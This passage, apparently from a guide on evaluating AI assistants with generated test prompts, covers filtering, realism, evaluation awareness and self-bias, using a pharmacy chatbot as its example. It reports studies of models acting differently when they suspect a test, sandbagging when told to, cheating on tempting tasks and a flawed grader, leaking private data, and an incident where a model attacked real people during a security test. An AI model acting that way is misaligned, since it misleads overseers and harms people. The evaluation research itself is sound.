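| "Answer" | 200 | 186 | 2% |
| "Refer", risk stated openly | 120 | 114 | 5% |
| "Refer", risk mentioned in passing | 80 | 32 | 40% |

Filtering lowers the assistant's expected failure rate on "refer" prompts from 19% to about 13%, although the assistant hasn't changed. It also lowers the share of "refer" prompts in the set from 50% to 44%. The pharmacy could restore the balance by generating more "refer" prompts, but if the same filter screened them, most of the new ones would state the risk openly.

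Difficult prompts are more likely to be faulty, so the evaluator can't keep them all without checking them. *SPARQ* (2025) found that the generated problems a model solved least often were the least likely to be valid. But it checked validity using another model's answers, so that model's mistakes on hard problems could have produced part of the pattern. For *ARCH-B* (2026), four models answered 2,200 generated questions, and all four got the same 147 wrong. Those questions might have been hard, ambiguous or invalid, so people reviewed them.

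Filtering can leave the hard cases in place. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a reviewer model checked 31,777 generated question-answer pairs about German law and rejected about a quarter. All 441 pairs at the hardest level survived. Most of the rejections were at the easier levels, where reworded copies were common. Which cases a filter removes depends on its criteria, so the evaluator has to compare the set before and after filtering.

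Filtering can also change how models rank. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with at least two writing flaws from 12 established tests, some of the ten models they compared moved up or down by as many as two places. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the rankings less. The flawed questions may have distorted the original ranking, but the remaining questions may also have been easier or covered different subjects.

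### Keeping a log of removals

A log of what each filter removed lets the evaluator see how filtering changed the test set. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) published such a log in *RankJudge*, for a test of judge models in which each item is a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw. Their table shows how many pairs remained after each step.

| Step | Machine learning | Biomedicine | Finance |
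|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the pairs | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Check that the outlines are consistent | 397 | 400 | 397 |
| Check that the conversations follow them | 342 | 344 | 345 |
| Check factual claims against the source | 304 | 243 | 274 |
| Remove pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong | 263 | 208 | 232 |
| Remove faulty pairs that people found | 255 | 202 | 229 |
| Remove the hardest 5% | 240 | 194 | 218 |

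The three subjects started with equal numbers of pairs, but the final set has 24% more about machine learning than about biomedicine. Most of that difference comes from the factual check, which removed 29% of the remaining biomedical pairs and 11% of the machine-learning pairs. Without the log, a reader might think the generator wrote fewer biomedical pairs.

People read 120 of the 703 pairs that remained after the fifth step and found 17 (14%) faulty or ambiguous, even though those pairs had already passed three automatic checks. Most of the problems were among the hardest pairs, so Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5%, while acknowledging that hard pairs are also the most useful for comparing strong judges. Putting the removed pairs back hardly changed the ranking.

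For each prompt it removes, the pharmacy should save the text, topic, label, score and reason. The 2024 auditors saved their rejected questions in a separate file to check whether the judge had thrown out good ones. If the filter removed 48 of the 80 prompts that mention a risk in passing, a pharmacist can read those 48 in the log and put the valid ones back.

The pharmacy can also keep doubtful prompts in the set and mark them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), another test of judge models, marked 431 of its 2,092 items because the planted error was too obvious. One of the researchers read all 431 and confirmed that the errors and labels were correct. Recalculating the results without these items changed no score by more than 2.4 points. More than half of the marked items tested whether judges notice missing information, so deleting the marked items would have shrunk that part of the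 test most. The pharmacy could report the assistant's failure rate with and without the doubtful prompts, and have a pharmacist reread those prompts if the rates differ widely.

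## How generated prompts differ from real use

A set of prompts can pass all these checks and still differ from what customers send. Before launch, the pharmacy has no real messages to compare the prompts with. A university in the same position collected some by surveying its students, and the comparison changed which version of its chatbot looked best.

### Generated and real questions for a university chatbot

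*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares two sets of questions for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program (the retriever) finds relevant pages and a language model answers from them. Gemini Notebook, a Google tool, wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. To collect real questions, the researchers asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

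| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions in the three most common topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions answered by the three most-used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions that no single page could answer | 0% | 49% |

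The generated questions were spread across the documents, while students concentrated on a few practical matters. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of students' questions, but none of the generated ones covered it. Students also wrote questions as short as "Timetable?" or "Session end date?", while one generated question was a full sentence about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

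Kucia and Gawlik summarised the difference in topics with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each topic in the two sets, *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *H* is entropy measured in bits, then

divergence = *H*(*M*) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) / 2

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no topic in common. For example, if half of the pharmacy's generated questions were about painkillers but 90% of its customers' questions were, the divergence would be about 0.15. The divergence between the Warsaw sets was 0.203. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 on average, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

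The last row of the table matters most for testing. For 157 of the 322 student questions, the answer depended on live information or the student's own circumstances, or the question was too vague to match to one page. A generator that writes each question from a document will rarely produce questions like these. The pharmacy's customers will ask "Is my prescription ready?" and "Can I take it with the other one?" A test set written from medicine leaflets wouldn't show whether the assistant responds to such questions by checking another system, asking a clarifying question or passing the customer to a person.

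### How the generated set favoured a slower retriever

Kucia and Gawlik tested three retrievers on both sets. Dense retrieval compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of the pages. Hybrid retrieval also looks for matching keywords. Each score below is the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. The student scores cover only the 165 questions that had a right page.

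| Retriever | Generated | Students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A team that tested only on the generated questions would have chosen the hybrid retriever. On the students' questions, that retriever found the right page no more often than the fastest one and took eight times as long. Keyword matching helped with long questions full of specific terms, but it has little to match in a short question such as "Timetable?"

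The hybrid retriever's advantage disappeared on the students' questions. Dense retrieval with the same database scored slightly higher, at 0.545 compared with 0.527, but the difference is only three questions out of 165, so it is less safe to call this a reversal of the ranking, as the paper does. About half of the hybrid retriever's extra time over the fastest retriever came from the different database, and the other half came from keyword matching.

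The different mix of topics does not fully explain the fall in scores, since students' questions scored lower in six of the seven largest topics that the sets shared. The smaller number of questions does not explain it either, since the hybrid retriever never scored below 0.824 on 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because several pages may answer a short question and the researchers counted only one as right.

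Even the lower scores may overstate how well the retrievers work. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also have scored 0.545 on the students' questions, compared with 0.233 on the generated ones. Such a program would need to know in advance which pages would be requested most, but the comparison shows how much of a score can come from a few popular pages.

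The study covers one faculty, and its real questions came from a survey rather than chatbot logs. Kucia and Gawlik suggest that people may write more briefly in a survey than to an assistant that might help them. They also used Gemini Notebook's default settings, so a template asking for short questions on the expected topics would probably have narrowed the gap.

They recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch and comparing them with the generated set. The pharmacy could have counter staff write down customers' questions for a week. Spoken questions would show which topics are common, though not how people type. A hundred questions would be enough to show that about half need live information, give or take about 10 percentage points. But a topic that makes up 1% of questions would have a 37% chance of not appearing.

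### A protective instruction that seemed useless

Artificial test material can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a safeguard works. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would read out private data from a picture. A program made 500 images of sticky notes, each with an item such as a password or a date of birth. In the accompanying message, the user claimed that they had found the note, owned the information and couldn't read the handwriting. A reply failed if it contained the whole item. The team repeated the test with a protective instruction, and ran both versions on 25 real screenshots of emails, forms, chats and other documents.

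| Model | Synthetic images | With instruction | Real images | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |

The instruction did not appear to help Gemini on the synthetic images, but on the real ones it reduced the leaks from 12 in 24 to none (one request failed). The sample is small, so the true leak rate with the instruction could be as high as 14%, which is still far below the 50% without it. The instruction also worked when the team gave Gemini the private data as plain text, so Wang and colleagues conclude that something about the sticky-note template made the instruction fail.

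A simpler explanation may be that the instruction never reached the model in the synthetic test, which would account for Gemini leaking data in exactly 303 of the 500 images both with and without the instruction. Someone would need to repeat the test to rule this out. Either way, a team that relied on the synthetic result would have wrongly discarded a useful safeguard.

The program had varied the notes' colours, their positions and the ink, but all 500 were sticky notes. A large sample from one template gives precise results for that template only. In a smaller test with 96 images, changing one sentence in the accompanying message reversed which model looked safer. With the handwriting story, Claude leaked data 86.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 36.5% of the time. When the user instead claimed to need the records for compliance, Claude's rate fell to 38.5% and GPT-5.2's rose to 53.1%.

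### When a prompt reads like a test

An artificial prompt can also trigger evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that a prompt is probably a test. This is partly a data quality problem. If evaluation awareness changes the target's behavior, its reply to a test-like prompt is poor evidence of what customers will get.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this recognition inside Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model pairs of short exchanges about whether it was being evaluated, identical except that the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then compared the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each token. The average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions gave them a direction, *d*, to use as a probe. For a new prompt of *N* tokens,

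score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *aᵢ* · *d*

where *aᵢ* is the internal state at token *i*. A threshold on the score separates prompts that look like tests from those that look like ordinary use.

On a set of test and real-use prompts, the best such probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. So the model's internal state held information that separates tests from real use, although the probe often made mistakes.

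The team then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. The 37% set had concise prompts about realistic situations. Prompts that looked like tests tended to be slightly longer and more structured. Some real users' mathematics questions also triggered the probe because they resembled exam problems. The two sets with the highest shares included conversations that another model had scripted, which may have made them look more artificial.

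Newer models often say openly that they suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. A short question about ibuprofen would presumably arouse less suspicion. But a message like "I have inadvertently administered two doses to my four-year-old daughter" might still make a model suspicious, where "gave her the fever stuff twice is that bad" would not.

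### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being evaluated. If the target suspects a test on a share *r* of the prompts, then

measured failure rate = *r* · *F*(suspects a test) + (1 − *r*) · *F*(does not)

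where each *F* is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant wrongly answers 20% of risky questions when it takes them to be real and 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, its measured failure rate is 5.6%, although customers would experience something closer to 20%. If it fails 20% of the time in both situations, its suspicion does no harm to the measurement.

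Experiments on the size of this effect disagree. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Altering the model's internal state along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real use recovered 83%. The model's internal state therefore contained information about being tested, but the model didn't seem to use it here. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would underperform without being told to.

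*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. A correct description and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

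A test-like prompt can therefore make a target look worse as well as better. If the pharmacy's assistant treats a question about a double dose as a test of its medical knowledge, it may answer when it would otherwise have left the question to a pharmacist.

In a small experiment from the same month, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at what the test measures, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a larger set of such traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. A low cheating rate on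 obvious traps may therefore overstate how honest a model is elsewhere. The author calls the work very tentative.

In Anthropic's own audits, according to cheema, a judge model linked signs of awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for the effect.

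To measure the effect on its own assistant, the pharmacy could have a pharmacist rewrite 50 of the formal prompts in the style of a hurried customer, without changing the facts that determine the label. If the assistant handles both versions of nearly every question the same way, the formal style probably isn't distorting the score much. If the results differ, the pharmacy should trust the versions that read like real messages, whether or not suspicion of a test caused the difference.

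### Tests built from real messages

One remedy is to build the test from real traffic, which OpenAI has called production evaluations. Its deployment simulation, described earlier, replays past conversations with an unreleased model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their forecasts without seeing what happened after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which was barely better than chance. Measured evaluation awareness in the simulation was also much closer to its level in real traffic than it was in traditional tests.

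Conversations are easier to replay than agents' work, which depends on files and other systems that may have changed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also discusses it alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

Outside evaluators, who don't have OpenAI's traffic, can start from public conversations. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an article about the method, reports a trial with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Forecasts from these were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 6 or 18 from private data and about 4 or 24 from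 WildChat. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models more often than chance.

WildChat probably resembles OpenAI's traffic more than a pharmacy's. Once the pharmacy has messages from its own customers, it would do better to use a small number of those as starting points. It could give the generator a few real messages for each topic and have it change the medicine, age or dose. In Suh and colleagues' training experiment, real openings made a simulated user more useful, but that is only indirect evidence for tests.

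Another remedy is to filter generated messages for realism, as EUDAIMONIA and Anthropic's Petri do. Nguyen and colleagues propose having a model use their probe's scores to rewrite prompts until they look less like tests, but they did not try it. Repeatedly rewriting prompts to satisfy one detector is risky, since UserLM-2.0 quickly learned to get past a fixed detector by writing in a way real users don't.

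Filtering also doesn't reveal missing topics, because a filter checks only the messages it receives. It can remove an oddly formal question about internships without showing that no message asks about the academic calendar. To find such gaps, the evaluator still needs some information from real users.

### Privacy and rare cases

Real messages to a pharmacy contain health information, and deleting names doesn't always make them anonymous. A message that mentions a rare disease, an occupation and a village may identify its writer. The pharmacy would need customers' permission or another lawful basis to reuse these messages, and it should not send them to an outside generator without checking what data the provider keeps.

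A company can learn a good deal about real use without keeping customers' messages. Staff could record each message's topic and length, whether it needed live information and whether the customer left out an important fact. The evaluator could then request generated prompts in the same proportions. These prompts would match real messages in topic and length, but would probably lack the unexpected phrasings and combinations of facts that make real messages valuable.

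Real traffic also has a weakness, because it contains few examples of rare events. If one message in 2,000 is about a child's double dose, a random sample of 400 messages has only an 18% chance of including one. In Warsaw, answering the students' questions required only 53 pages, so the generated questions were a better test of whether the retriever would find the others.

The pharmacy therefore needs both real and generated prompts, scored separately. The generated set can include 50 prompts about double doses, several about herbal remedies, and at least one about every medicine the assistant is supposed to cover.

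### Stress tests

AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, read quite differently from real chats. Many evaluators would say that a stress test doesn't have to resemble ordinary traffic, since a confirmed failure is worth fixing even if the prompt was odd.

This reply is right for claims that a failure is possible. It also works when a team wants to know whether a repair fixed a known fault or a new version broke something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses simulated conversations this way before customers use a new service agent. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the simulations caught failed calls to other software and a faulty configuration. The bank values them for development decisions but doesn't expect them to reproduce real use perfectly. It bases release decisions on live results from customers.

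A failure also counts when the tested model appears to have thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

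The reply doesn't justify claims about how often customers will see a failure or, as the sticky notes showed, claims that a safeguard is useless. It is weakest when the target passes. An assistant may recognise and refuse 200 obvious attempts to get a prescription medicine, but still give in to a customer who mentions, halfway through a question about delivery, that the prescription is at home.

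## Testing models on prompts that one of them wrote

A set of prompts can resemble real use and still be unfair to some of the models being tested. Suppose the pharmacy has narrowed its choice to two models, A and B, and A wrote the 400 prompts. If A does better, the pharmacy can't tell whether A is the better assistant or the test suits it. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote or graded.

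### Measuring self-bias

A high score on a model's own test doesn't prove self-bias, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compared each model with a group of reference models that took the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made test

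For example, if a model scores 72% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.20. If it scores 55% on a human-made test of the same skill and the reference models average 50%, its relative performance there is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, which equals 6 percentage points on its own test.

In one study, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests and took one another's. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The human-made tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions from many subjects.

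Some of the models had probably seen the human-made questions in training, which would inflate their scores on those tests. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This prior exposure makes the self-bias of those models look too small and that of the others too large. The errors cancel out in the averages because the seven models also served as the reference group.

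### Shared mistakes, topics and style

Yuan and colleagues measured three possible causes separately. To isolate wrong labels, they had a model write the answer key for human-written questions. To isolate style, they had it reword human-written questions and kept the human answers. To isolate the choice of topic, they had someone else reword and answer the model's own questions.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
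|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. Wrong labels make up 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. For the choice of topic, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators, who would have been impractical at that scale, so that figure may include o3-mini's own mistakes. The other two parts didn't need a substitute because they started from human-written questions with human answers.

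Wrong labels matter so much because a model tends to repeat its labeling mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose a question about a herbal remedy is unclear, and model A answers "refer" 90% of the time while model B does 30% of the time. If A writes the label and then takes the test, its answer matches its label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). B's answer matches its own label 58% of the time. When one model writes the label and the other takes the test, the two match only 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). These figures are the same whichever answer is right. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, agreement is at least as high when each model labels its own test as when the labels come from the whole group.

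The pharmacy has pharmacists check every label, which should remove the largest part of the bias. A could still have an advantage because it chose the situations and wrote them in its own style.

### Writing the test and grading the replies

Many tests of chat assistants have no answer key, so a judge has to grade the replies. If the same model writes the prompts and grades the replies, it can gain an advantage at both steps. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

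The table shows each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the test it wrote. Someone who used only Claude's test would therefore have chosen Claude as the translator, although it came last on the other two models' tests.

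The team ran two more versions to separate the two sources of bias. In one, the models wrote the texts but a separate translation-scoring program graded the translations. In the other, the models graded translations of texts that people had written. The next table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests.

| Role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
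| Writing only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grading only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writing and grading | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases add up. A model may find text in its own style easier to translate, and it may then recognise and prefer its own wording when it grades. The figures partly support this. Every model had a larger advantage when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations than when it only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 had a larger advantage when they only graded than when they did both. The grading-only version used different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but grading appears to be the bigger problem. An evaluator who can use only one outside model should probably use it as the judge.

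Part of the writing bias came from repetitive text. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed, and 22% of Gemini's texts were broken, repeating the same phrases over and over. When the team kept only the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts, the advantage from writing was smaller than with the 50 most similar. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. Variety reduced the bias less when the models also graded, with GPT-4.1's advantage falling only from 0.28 to 0.27.

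The template also affected how hard the texts were. When a model had to write a reference translation with each text, translations of those texts scored better than when it wrote the texts alone, probably because it avoided sentences it couldn't translate. A generator that has to supply a reference answer with each pharmacy question might also avoid questions it can't answer. Asking for only the questions reduces this problem, but the models in the translation study still favoured themselves.

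### Why the effect is hard to see in widely used languages

The researchers chose languages with little training data because the models translate them imperfectly. On Gemini's Chinese-to-English test, all three translators scored between 5.998 and 6 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score on its own test, but the scores had almost no room to differ. A tiny bias on an easy task doesn't show that the bias would stay small on a harder one.

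Self-bias may also be smaller in languages that the models know well. When the models wrote texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, their writing was more varied and their advantage was at most 0.15 places. In a second experiment, the models wrote open-ended questions for a chatbot and graded the answers. Gemini and Claude clearly favoured themselves in Bemba but hardly at all in English or Korean, and Xu and colleagues describe the bias in these two languages as near zero. But GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 places in all three languages, so the pharmacy can't assume that writing its prompts in English will prevent self-bias.

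### Averages can hide a biased result

Some newer tests show no self-bias on average. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that involve outside software tools, and it used several model families to write them. On average, models did only 0.5 percentage points better on tasks from their own family than on the rest. Individual differences were much larger. GPT-5.4 mini did 28 points better on its own family's tasks, while MiniMax M3 did 19 points worse.

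GLM-5.1, which ranked close to the top, succeeded on 71.9% of the tasks written by its own model family and 46.4% of the others. Its overall score was 50.3%, so its family must have written about 15% of the tasks it was tested on. Without those tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead. A small share of favourable tasks can therefore change a close ranking.

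These are raw success rates, so they don't account for one family's tasks being easier for all models. Zheng and colleagues define family advantage similarly, as a model's average score on its own family's tests minus its average on the other tests. *DevBench* (2026), a test of code-writing models, handles this better. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks. Models passed only slightly more often on tasks from their own family, after adjusting for the strength of the model, the source of the task and several other factors, and the difference could have been due to chance. The three sets of tasks also ranked models similarly, with pairwise rank correlations of at least 0.91.

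People reviewed the tasks in *DevBench*, and their review may have removed many of the shared mistakes that caused most of the bias in mathematics. The *DevBench* result is somewhat reassuring about carefully checked tasks, but less so about chat replies graded by a related model.

### Ways to reduce self-bias

SILENCER is also the name of the method that Yuan and colleagues developed to reduce self-bias. It uses several generators and has five parts:

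- **Pooled attributes.** Each generator lists ways in which the questions could differ, such as topic or number of steps. Every generator then works from a combined version of these lists.
- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A generator picked at random rewords each question.
- **Label calibration.** The other generators answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, and then decides on the final label.
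- **Mixing.** The final set contains questions from all the generators.
- **Weighting by agreement.** Generators whose tests agree better with the combined results contribute more questions.

To set the weights, a program first counts all the tests equally and calculates every model's average score. It then measures how closely each test's scores follow those averages, gives more weight to the tests that follow them best, and recalculates the averages. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

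The next table shows the average self-bias and the Pearson correlation with the human-made test. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the models' scores on the two tests lie on a straight line. The starting biases differ slightly from those above because the team used a larger pool of reference models.

| Method | Mathematics: bias | Correlation | Language: bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
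| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Pooled attributes only | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| All three, mixed by weight | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and lowered self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens.

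Most of the reduction came from mixing. According to o3-mini, label calibration raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one label in nine was still wrong. Calibration may have helped mainly by making the remaining mistakes less like the generator's. The pharmacy's label checks should do more than this calibration did.

Mixing prompts from several generators seems to reduce bias largely by dilution. If a model has a bias of 0.100 on its own test and writes only a third of the mixed set, its bias should fall to about 0.033. With three generators, the team measured 0.031. Weighting the tests raised the correlation only from 0.909 to 0.912 with three generators, but from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven. Weighting can also discount a test because it disagrees with the others, when it may be the only one that covers a particular weakness.

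Splitting the prompt writing among the models under comparison is fair only if each one writes an equal share. If A and B each write half the prompts and the pharmacy also tests a third model, C, then A and B keep half their advantage and C gets none. A generator unrelated to the candidates avoids this problem, although models from different developers may still share habits. *DevBench* points out that code models learn from much of the same data, so mixing generators can't remove every bias.

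### Agreement with human-made tests

Despite these biases, some generated tests score models much as human-made tests do. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, a method that needs only a short description of the skill to test. The generator proposes topics and ways to make questions harder, then writes each question in steps and checks each step. It also answers each question several times. If its most common answer differs from the label, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one. It uses the questions it often gets wrong as examples for writing harder ones.

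With GPT-4o mini as the generator, BenchMaker wrote 500 questions for each of 13 subjects at about half a cent per question. The scores of 21 models on these questions correlated at 0.969 with their scores on MMLU-Pro. The correlations were 0.946 for a test of common sense and 0.931 for mathematics.

The labels were less reliable than those in the human-made tests in two of the three subjects. Relative to a score of 1 for the human-made tests, a model judge scored label correctness at 0.92 in mathematics, 0.99 in common sense and 1.03 in language understanding. The researchers read 80 questions themselves and found three wrong labels and three confusing questions, or 7.5% of the sample. The judge caught only half of these six problems.

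The correlation can rise even when the labels get worse. When the team made BenchMaker's mathematics questions harder and more varied, label correctness fell from 0.99 to 0.92, but the correlation rose from 0.851 to 0.931. The harder questions probably separated the models better, which outweighed the extra errors.

The 0.969 result also avoids the problem of self-bias, because GPT-4o mini was not one of the 21 models. The paper argues that wrong labels don't change which of two models is really ahead, but this assumes that both models match the wrong labels equally often. Without that assumption,

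measured gap = (1 − *e*)(*a* − *b*) + *e*(*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ)

where *e* is the share of wrong labels, *a* and *b* are the two models' accuracies on correctly labelled questions, and *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ are how often each one matches a wrong label. If 5% of the labels are wrong, and A wrote them and matches 80% of the wrong ones while B matches 30%, A gains 2.5 percentage points. That's enough to put A ahead of an equally good model, and collecting more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

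### Questions written from documents

Giving the generator a document reduces its need to rely on memory. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split documents into sections and had a model list the topics in each section and write one question per topic. They compared these questions with human-written questions about the same passages, taken from 12 datasets. A model had first reworded the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage.

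Multiple-choice questions from a mix of five generators ranked the tested models much as the human-written questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The scores themselves agreed less well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74, so a generated test can put models in roughly the right order without showing how well each would do on the human-written questions. For questions without answer options, the rank correlation was only 0.61.

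Some generators wrote questions that were too easy. Each question had to make sense without the document, and several generators added so much detail that it helped the tested model find the answer. The problem was worst with GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on its questions, and the Pearson correlation for its set was only 0.28. The larger GPT-4.1 also had a lower correlation than several open models, at 0.58, while Llama 4 Maverick had the highest on multiple-choice questions, at 0.82. The mix of five generators had a lower correlation than Llama 4 Maverick alone, so adding generators doesn't always make a test more accurate, even if it makes it fairer.

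Long questions could cause the same problem for the pharmacy, since an assistant that gets every detail at the start doesn't have to ask for any.

In a further test, the researchers used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro. The Pearson correlation was 0.78. They read 120 of the generated questions and found that 9 (7.5%) were unsound or had an incorrect answer. They say the method isn't yet suitable for testing the most capable models, though many applications use weaker ones.

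### Fully synthetic sets

In April 2026, Sordo and colleagues generated questions and answers without any source documents and compared them with Mintaka, a human-made collection of general-knowledge questions, in English and Italian. Even the hardest generated sets were easier than Mintaka, by an average of 5.7% of the ten-point scale.

The average combines different effects on the two models tested. In English, the generated questions raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.57 points and that of the much weaker Llama 2 13B by 1.09 points, so the gap between them shrank from 2.48 points to 1.96. In Italian, the gap grew from 3.72 points to 4.23. A generated set can therefore make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look smaller or larger than it is.

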